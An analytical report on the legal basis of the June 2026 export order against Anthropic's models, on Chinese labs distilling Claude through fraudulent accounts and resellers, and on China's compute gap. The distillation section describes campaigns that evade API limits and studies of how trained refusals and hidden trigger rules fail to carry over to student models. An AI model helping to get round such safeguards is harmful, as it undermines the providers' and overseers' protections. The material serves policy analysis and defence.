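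The government's best argument for a worldwide ban on this basis is that a customer in Canada could be a front for Chinese intelligence, and Anthropic couldn't tell. The regulation does cover diversion through third countries, but it refers to "specific" exports, and it's hard to see how every use by every foreigner is specific. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that before June, Commerce had typically used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers. Under the same regulation, officials must review licence applications with a presumption of denial. Anthropic could apply, but on paper it had little chance of getting a licence, which may be why the way out was an exemption.

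Commerce did not use another tool, the Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights, which had not been formally rescinded as of June. Using it would have meant reviving a policy that the Trump administration had publicly condemned, and it would have achieved less because API customers never receive the weights.

### Whether answering a query is an export

Export law applies when something crosses a border or reaches a foreign person. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that might be exported when a person in Paris asks Fable 5 a question: the model's weights, the answer, and access to the running model.

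Export law fits model weights best, because whoever holds them has the technology itself. Sending a query doesn't move the weights, but copying them to a data centre in Frankfurt to serve European customers faster would be an ordinary export. A licence requirement for weights could therefore affect where a company runs its models without restricting the queries users send.

A model's answer to a user abroad crosses the border. Export law defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using controlled items, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15* (2016), a company can release technology to a foreign person through a written exchange. If a model explains to a user abroad how to build a controlled missile part, the answer may well be an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that a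 foreigner who uses an application on an American server receives no software, but allowed that technology might be exported in the process.

This theory can justify blocking some answers, but it has trouble justifying a ban on the whole model, which mostly produces things like translations, recipes and ordinary computer code. The government has to argue that only a general ban will work because the model's filters are too weak to hold back the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about that factual claim. The letter's controls also applied to the models themselves, and it did not mention particular outputs.

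That leaves access itself, which the order cut off. The main obstacle for the government here is BIS's past opinions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a provider of rented computing ships nothing to the user and need not ask about customers' nationality. Those customers were running their own programs on rented machines, which differs from using a provider's model. The 2014 opinion comes closer to a chatbot, since the customer uses the provider's program without downloading it, and BIS reached the same result.

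An opinion letter answers one company's question on one set of facts, and an agency can change its position. The definitions would be harder to get around. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that a release must reveal technology or source code, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone does not do so. A Fable user sees only the reply, not the weights, architecture or code.

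The government could answer this by pointing to distillation, in which access does transfer some of the technology, one reply at a time. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States don't cover object code. The possibility of reconstruction is therefore not enough by itself to constitute a release.

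The comparison is good but doesn't settle every case. The exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export, so the exclusion helps a foreign user in Chicago more than one in Paris. For the user in Paris, the better reply is that no code leaves the server.

Congress has acted as though existing law does not cover remote access. The *Remote Access Security Act*, which has passed the House, would let the government control "remote access" as well as exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, where the Commerce Secretary finds a serious risk. The bill would give Commerce a much stronger legal basis for an order like the one of June 12, at least for models it has brought under control. It does not prove that Commerce lacks this power today, since legislators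 sometimes write down what they think the law already means. Its Senate sponsors said only that current law "does not explicitly address" remote access.

Kevin Wolf, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model." BIS's later November rule fits his view, since it applied the licence requirement to the chips and not to their rental. The government's theory looks weak for ordinary queries but plausible for a small class of dangerous answers.

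Anthropic would also have had a difficult case. The Harvard essay suggests that the company could invoke the exclusion for published software because Fable 5 was so widely used. But it would be awkward to argue both that users receive nothing when they query the model and that the model has been published to them. Anthropic's terms also bar whole countries, so it's doubtful that the company made the model available without restriction. The publication argument fails altogether for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

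No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Another company that received such a letter would have to choose, as Anthropic did, between obeying a legally doubtful order and risking prosecution.

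### What the deemed-export rule adds

Under the deemed-export rule, the order also applies inside the United States, depending on the user's nationality. Two colleagues in the same Chicago office could send the same question, and only the foreign national's would count as an export. Had the order covered only ordinary exports, Anthropic could have blocked foreign traffic, though imperfectly, and kept its American customers.

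This part of the order, which forced Anthropic to shut out everyone, had weaker legal support than the rest. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. The rule goes by the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

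### Three hard cases

Company rules, the June order and the older reading of export law give different answers for the same user.

| User | Anthropic's own rules | Order of June 12 | Older reading of export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic | Allowed | Barred; exempt for Mythos 5 from June 26 | Handling weights may be a deemed export; asking questions is not |
| Hospital in France | Fable 5 allowed; Mythos 5 by approval only | Barred until the order ended | No export, unless an answer contains controlled technology |
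| Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese firm | Barred | Not a "foreign person", though its foreign staff are | No export while everything stays in the United States |

The deemed-export rule fits the engineer's case best. If her job lets her copy or inspect the weights, her employer is giving a foreign national the technology itself. Whether that requires a licence depends on whether the government controls those weights, and since November no entry on the control list has specifically covered them. If she only uses the model to write code, she learns no more about its workings than a customer would. The June order did not distinguish between these two kinds of access. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards and, in the longer run, make it hard for American labs to hire foreign talent. The military-intelligence rule does not name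 India, so in her case the government would have had to argue that she might pass the technology on.

The hospital may be using Fable 5 without knowing it, for example through software that drafts discharge letters by sending each request to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that export compliance could extend to such embedded API calls and to any system that routes data to a controlled model. Discharge letters don't help anyone build a weapon, so a control on dangerous answers would not affect the hospital's use of this software, but a control on access to the model would. The hospital's security team might also want to use Mythos 5 to find holes in the hospital's own network, but it would have still been waiting for access when American organisations got the model back after June 26. The think tank CEPA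 argues that the shutdown hurt defenders of this kind.

Under export law, a company incorporated in the United States is American, whoever owns it. An order written to keep the models from Chinese military intelligence therefore covered the French hospital but not, on its terms, a Chinese firm's Delaware subsidiary with American staff. The chip rules, which depend on a company's ultimate parent, avoid this problem abroad but not inside the United States. If the subsidiary sent controlled technology from the model's answers to Hangzhou, that could be an export, but the subsidiary would be the exporter, and Anthropic might never find out. Anthropic's ownership rule excludes the subsidiary from the start, if the subsidiary discloses who owns it.

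## Training on a rival's model outputs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally forbid customers from using their models' answers to build a competing model. Since February 2026, all three have reported organised efforts to do so anyway. They have counted the requests but haven't shown how much the resulting models improved. Estimates of how much distillation contributes therefore rely on rough arithmetic and small experiments.

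### Probabilities, text and grades

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original method in 2015. It uses a strong "teacher" model to train a "student", which is usually smaller. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next, and then picking one. In the original method the student has access to all of these probabilities, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

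loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose a text reads "She poured the tea into the". The teacher model might give "cup" a probability of 60%, "mug" 25% and "bicycle" almost zero. From this one example, the student model learns that "mug" is also a good choice and "bicycle" is not.

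Today people mostly use "distillation" more loosely, to mean training on text that another model has written. The student gets only the token the teacher picked, say "cup", and training reduces −log q("cup"). In that sample, "mug" and "bicycle" count as equally wrong. Over many samples the two methods push the student in the same direction, because "mug" turns up in about a quarter of them. But each sample carries less information, so the student needs many more of them.

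An API allows only the looser method because it returns text. Some providers have also returned probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but the original method needs them for every token in the vocabulary. It also needs both models to divide text into the same tokens, and rival labs' models usually don't.

A developer can also use a rival's model as a grader. The developer's own model writes several answers, the rival's model scores them against a checklist, and the developer trains its model to write more like the answers that scored well. A Reuters report on OpenAI's complaints, carried by The News, describes only this kind of distillation. Developers also ask strong models to write practice problems or clean up existing data, and some of them call that distillation too.

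Training on a teacher model's text helps most in supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage of post-training. The most useful text is the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. The Frontier Model Forum describes these traces as a prime target for distillation, and providers usually hide them from customers, partly to prevent it.

### What the companies have reported

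In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic didn't define "exchange", but it presumably means one request and its answer.

The three labs' campaigns differed in scale and purpose. In 150,000 exchanges, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and rewrite politically sensitive questions so they would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered coding, data analysis, computer vision and tool use. MiniMax's 13 million were mostly about coding and tool use. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

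Anthropic said it identified the labs with "high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It did not publish the underlying records.

Anthropic made a larger allegation in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on June 10, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic said the campaign would help China reach the abilities of its gated model, Mythos Preview, sooner.

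The numbers had grown again by September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports the newer figures and an advisory in which American security agencies made similar accusations. All the counts in this table come from Anthropic and are minimums.

| Lab | February disclosure | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
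| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million, April 22 to June 5 | 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The columns cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even allowing for the overlap, at least 122 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were not in the June letter. Either most of the traffic came after June 5 or Anthropic had missed much of it at first. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound".

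OpenAI's reports contain fewer numbers. In a February 12 memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs and of using new methods to hide it (Taipei Times, 2026). On September 30 it accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026). Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

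The accused labs may get a model's outputs through resellers instead of their own accounts. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a market of resellers who offer people in China access to American models, often far below the official price. Their customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. Some resellers also sell records of these customers' requests and the models' answers to model developers, so a student's homework question may end up in a training set without any lab having asked it. A reseller's account may also carry several kinds of traffic, and Anthropic itself says that one network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Counting the exchanges that belong to one lab therefore takes judgement.

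The best evidence from outside the American labs is a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that these documents describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American ones. The practice is therefore real, even if Anthropic's counts are wrong.

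### Lambert's estimate

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, turned the February figures into an amount of training text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in his newsletter, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot and MiniMax together had 16.4 million exchanges:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

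16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Lambert rounds this to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 held 20 billion, so the two labs could have collected 7 to 20 times as much. He thinks a set ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be reasonable and could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, which he expects to have a negligible effect.

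The September figures weaken his point about DeepSeek. Its 12.1 million exchanges would amount to 120 to 300 billion tokens in two weeks, and Alibaba's 151 million to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. These totals probably overstate the useful training data by a lot. On long coding tasks, the software resends the earlier conversation with each new request, so the same text may be counted many times. Developers also discard much of what they collect, and some of the traffic may just be engineers using Claude to write code.

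### Reasons to think the gain is limited

Lambert's main argument concerns reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. The student model tries a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training software makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The attempts have to be the student's own, because the purpose is to find out which of its methods work. A transcript from Claude shows how Claude would solve the problem, perhaps with steps the student would never have tried.

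Producing these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and the student has to produce them on its developer's chips. A lab that is short of chips can't make up for this by buying API access. Lambert adds in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to, so distillation accounts for a shrinking share.

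He also doubts that copying the strongest model works especially well. Teams that publish their training data have had trouble switching to stronger teachers, and the best teacher was often a smaller model they hadn't expected. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on safety training. A small Qwen model lost 22.6 percentage points on reasoning tests after training on data from a DeepSeek model of about the same size. Because the teacher was weak, the result is little evidence about Claude, but it shows that training on another developer's outputs can harm a model.

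Timing also limits the gain. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late for its outputs to have been used to train Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2. They could still help train those models' successors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

The argument from reinforcement learning is right about the attempts, but it leaves out that reinforcement learning also needs problems to practise on and a grader. Lambert himself says that good problems are often the hardest thing to get, and Anthropic says that some labs used Claude to generate tens of thousands of them. On the grader, Lambert replies that grading by a language model is messy and that using the strongest models for it would cost too much.

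Researchers are also combining the two approaches. In one method described by the Frontier Model Forum, a second model learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and the student earns a reward when the second model can't tell them apart. The student trains on its own attempts, but they are judged against the teacher's text. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) tries to improve this kind of training for small models when the teacher is available only through queries. The student's developer still needs computing power to generate all the attempts, so even a good version would not replace the missing chips.

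### Reasons to think it saves a lot

Collecting text from a rival's model is very cheap by industry standards. Claude's mid-range model cost about $15 per million tokens of output in early 2026. At that price, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $2.3 million to $6 million, even if Anthropic had billed every token as output and the resellers had given no discount. A leading system costs hundreds of millions. The collected text replaces part of the work of producing good examples, which otherwise takes paid experts or a great deal of the lab's own compute, but the lab still has to do the pre-training and reinforcement learning to build a frontier model.

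Lambert accepts much of this. He calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" for any lab that has money but too few chips, and he thinks it can help a lab catch up quickly in a skill for which it has no training data of its own. His example is a physics test on which American models are far ahead. A Chinese lab could collect a frontier model's worked answers to such problems and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. But he denies that distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training or that anyone could easily express the gain in months.

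Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, reaches a similar view in his newsletter, Interconnected. He argues the labs distil mainly because they lack data. American labs buy training examples from companies that pay programmers and consultants to write them, and China has no comparable industry. Xu thinks one would grow quickly if distillation stopped, so the labs would suffer only a temporary setback. He expected independent labs such as Moonshot to depend on distillation much more than labs inside large companies, which can use data from the rest of the business.

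News of the Alibaba letter came out soon afterwards. If Anthropic is right, Alibaba collected Claude's outputs on the largest scale yet reported, despite having plenty of data of its own. That suggests distillation does more than make up for a lack of data, though it may just be so cheap that even a small gain justifies it.

ByteDance's conduct is some evidence that developers expect more than a small gain from distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. The account also serves ByteDance's interests, because it came out while the US government was threatening sanctions over distillation.

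Anthropic makes the strongest claim, that the Chinese labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". If so, those advances are weaker evidence that chip controls have failed. But the February disclosure includes no test of any Chinese model with and without the data from Claude, and only the Chinese labs could train both versions. SCSP, a Washington group that wants stronger protection for American models, concedes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) that test scores alone cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

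### Experiments on small models

*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a small-scale version of the missing comparison. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from three commercial models. For comparison, they trained another copy on questions and final answers only. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

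| Training of the student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Part of the huge gain on the school problems probably has little to do with mathematical skill. The untrained model scored below 1%, which suggests that it often failed to give answers in the form the test expected, and training on the worked solutions would have fixed that. On the harder problems, the solutions added only 1 to 5 percentage points over training on final answers. This fits Lambert's view that distillation gives a quick start in a new skill but leaves most of the hard work to be done, though results from a model with three billion weights can't show how much a frontier developer would gain.

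The researchers also trained student models on summaries of the reasoning, which is the most that many providers show. The summaries helped, but less than full traces did. Hiding the traces should therefore reduce the gain from distillation but not eliminate it. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens extracted through its platform by 90 to 99 percent, though EconoTimes reports that it described the results as early. If Lambert is right that text without the reasoning is very hard to train on, this cut matters more than any change in the number of exchanges.

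*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that a lab can also get more from a given number of queries by using them all on one valuable skill. The campaigns Anthropic described mostly did this, most often targeting coding and tool use.

### Whether the safeguards carry over

Anthropic's security argument is that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so people could use them to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Part of this follows from Claude's design, because some of its protection comes from separate filters that check requests and answers, and a model trained on Claude's answers can't learn those filters.

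A teacher model's habit of refusing dangerous requests could in principle pass to a student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested a simplified version by giving teacher models a hidden rule to refuse whenever a certain trigger appeared, which they followed almost every time. Students trained only on the teachers' text picked up little of the rule, while students trained to match the teachers' probabilities could pick up substantially more. This supports Anthropic's position, since an API provides only text. But an artificial trigger is much narrower than a general reluctance to help with weapons, and the same study found that some broader traits do pass through text.

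Other experiments give mixed results. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared students of reasoning models with ordinary fine-tuned models. On harmless prompts, the students produced toxic text slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7%) and stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%), but they protected private information better. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the student's safety depended on the teacher, and some larger, more capable teachers did worse than smaller ones with certain students.

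The developer's choice of data probably matters more than any of this. Coding transcripts contain few dangerous requests, so they give the student few refusals to imitate. A developer who wants refusals can collect them on purpose. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites work that did so, along with studies in which training on a well-behaved teacher's text made the student less safe. Any lab can also add its own safety training afterwards.

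Anthropic is therefore probably right that the safeguards mostly don't carry over. If a lab reached the same abilities without Claude, its safeguards would also depend on what its own staff added. Distillation adds danger by giving a lab abilities sooner, and nobody has measured how large that gain in abilities is.

### The phrase "distillation attack"

Anthropic calls these campaigns "distillation attacks", though it also describes distillation in its disclosure as a widely used and legitimate method. The Frontier Model Forum, whose issue brief came out the same day, prefers "adversarial distillation". SCSP says the key distinction is authorisation, and that it is concerned with systematic copying through deception.

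Lambert objects to the phrase in *The distillation panic*. He argues that the wrong is getting round an API's limits or lying about one's identity, and that people should call this jailbreaking or abuse. He fears that talk of "attacks" will make a standard technique sound criminal and lead to rules that hurt American academics and small companies, while Chinese labs carry on regardless. He has a stake in this, since the Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models. He says Nvidia's Nemotron models are also largely distilled, from Chinese open-weight models.

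*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says the allegations are an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold China back. Critics can fairly object to the word "attack" because distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge about 25,000 false accounts.

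American companies also distil one another's models. During the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his AI company, xAI, had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies," Musk said. When pressed on whether that meant yes, he answered, "Partly." His admission about xAI is credible because it was awkward for him. His remark about other companies is weaker evidence because it made xAI's conduct look normal, but Lambert also thinks that most startups and research groups with less money than xAI have very likely done the same.

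## Evidence on whether restrictions slow Chinese developers

Chip restrictions slow Chinese developers only if they reduce the compute those developers can use and having less compute delays their models. There is fairly good evidence that the restrictions reduce compute. It is harder to establish that having less compute delays the models, because Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier on far less compute.

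### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total AI compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This total includes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and is about an eighth of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute alone at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, counting both the number of chips and the performance of each. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output, which, taken literally, implies a wider gap of more than 200 to 1.

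Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck for now. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories make more of it. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Nvidia's lead in memory would therefore shrink almost sevenfold, but its lead in total computing power would shrink only about twofold. These figures imply a computing power gap of about 200 to 1 in 2026, possibly because they leave out foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled.

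Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Nobody outside Huawei can count the chips, so Epoch AI's researchers used satellite images to see which buildings were finished and whether the cooling fans were turning. They estimated the site's electrical power from its cooling equipment, then the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028.

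The world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months since. The Horinger site is therefore about two years behind the largest site. However, one site is weak evidence of China's total computing capacity, and Chinese labs can also use data centres in Malaysia.

Chinese developers are using more domestic chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger treats each of these chips as about half an H100, so the cluster would roughly match Horinger's current capacity. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

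Chinese chips are harder to use for training models than for serving them to users. Epoch AI describes the chips' software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can already support large training runs, though probably at a higher cost.

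The controls are not the only reason for the compute gap. Zhipu's entire 2025 revenue of $105 million would have bought 3,500 H100s at $30,000 each, so the company could not have matched Anthropic's spending even without the controls. But by July 2026 investors valued Zhipu at $65 billion, and it could probably have raised the money for many more chips than it could lawfully buy.

Chinese buyers' behavior is the best evidence that the restrictions constrain them. They rent chips abroad and pay smugglers. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that they also buy so many of Huawei's chips that the company has put off selling them abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If each H200 counts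 as one H100-equivalent, those chips would also roughly double the supply that ChinaTalk estimates China has.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The US government's measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which treats AI models like students taking an exam. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j. The probability that the model solves the task is

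p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then checks when American models first reached the Chinese model's level.

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

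DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. Much of the difference from CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. CAISI included some that were not public, which developers can't easily train for. On one of these, which involved rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls and may want them to look effective. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it ran the downloaded model on its own servers.

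CAISI's newer report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), compares the Zhipu model, released in June 2026, with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That makes the lag about six months. In cyber skills, GLM-5.2 was similar to a Claude model released only four months earlier.

Epoch AI also combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It later compared open-weight models with closed ones instead of comparing countries, but most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

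| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, spring 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
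| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |

Estimates of the lag can differ even when they use one organisation's data. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points on its index. It also reported that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The frontier may have moved faster than usual in early 2026, which could explain the discrepancy. Still, a difference of two or three months between published lags may be due more to the method than to the models.

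Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret, because their size depends on how hard the test is. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, puts the gap at around 3% in October. CAISI found GLM-5.2 less than 2 points behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a set of graduate-level science questions, because both models scored above 90%, but 38 points behind on the program-rewriting test.

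Most estimates suggest that the lag shortened in 2026. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put it at four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a gap people had put at six to nine months might now be three to five. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model's cyber skills significantly below those of the most recent frontier models.

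### What the compute gap predicts

A simple model shows what lag to expect. Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor g each year as algorithms improve, and the follower has 1/k of the leader's compute. When the leader can just afford the result, the follower still has to wait for the requirement to fall by a further factor of k. After t years it has fallen by g^t, so the wait ends when g^t = k, which gives

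lag = ln k / ln g

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats a tenfold compute gap as typical of Chinese labs, so k = 10. The value g = 3 is an assumption, slightly above the figure of about 2.5 for image recognition. The expected lag is then ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. The measured lags of four to eight months are a sixth to a third of that.

The formula leaves out that both sides keep buying chips. If the leader's and the follower's compute both grow by a factor h each year, the follower reaches the required amount sooner:

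lag = ln k / (ln g + ln h)

If compute doubles every seven months, the rate for the largest data centres, h is about 3.3. With k and g unchanged, the expected lag falls to about one year. This assumes that Chinese compute grows as fast as American compute, which the controls are meant to prevent, and that training compute grows at about the same rate as the largest data centres.

So part of the mismatch comes from treating compute as fixed, but a year is still longer than the measured lags. At these growth rates, a lag of four to eight months would correspond to a compute gap of about 2 to 5, and not 10. Several things could explain the rest:

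- Chinese labs learn from the leaders' work. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold gap, partly because American labs copy Chinese ideas too.
- Distillation lets them use the results of compute that someone else paid for. Epoch AI weakly guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap several times.
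- Some American labs use their compute badly. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-5 and still scored lower on the index.
- The measured lags may be too short, because developers tune their models to well-known tests and American labs may finish their own models long before release.

k is also uncertain. Epoch AI bases its estimate of a tenfold gap partly on spending, and Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. For individual models, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 16 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Under the first formula, that ratio implies a lag of two and a half years, but Kimi K2 Thinking came out less than seven months after the first American model to beat its score.

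Epoch AI still concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. But the formula is too crude to reliably convert a compute gap into a number of months.

### What Chinese labs say

People familiar with Moonshot's plans told reporters in November that the company expects its usual gap of about six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

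A longer interval between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as the last one. The lag grows daily until the next release, so its average exceeds the release-day lag by three months if releases come every six months, and by six months if they come yearly. Moving from six-month to yearly releases would therefore add about three months to the average lag, and more if the new models were also weaker.

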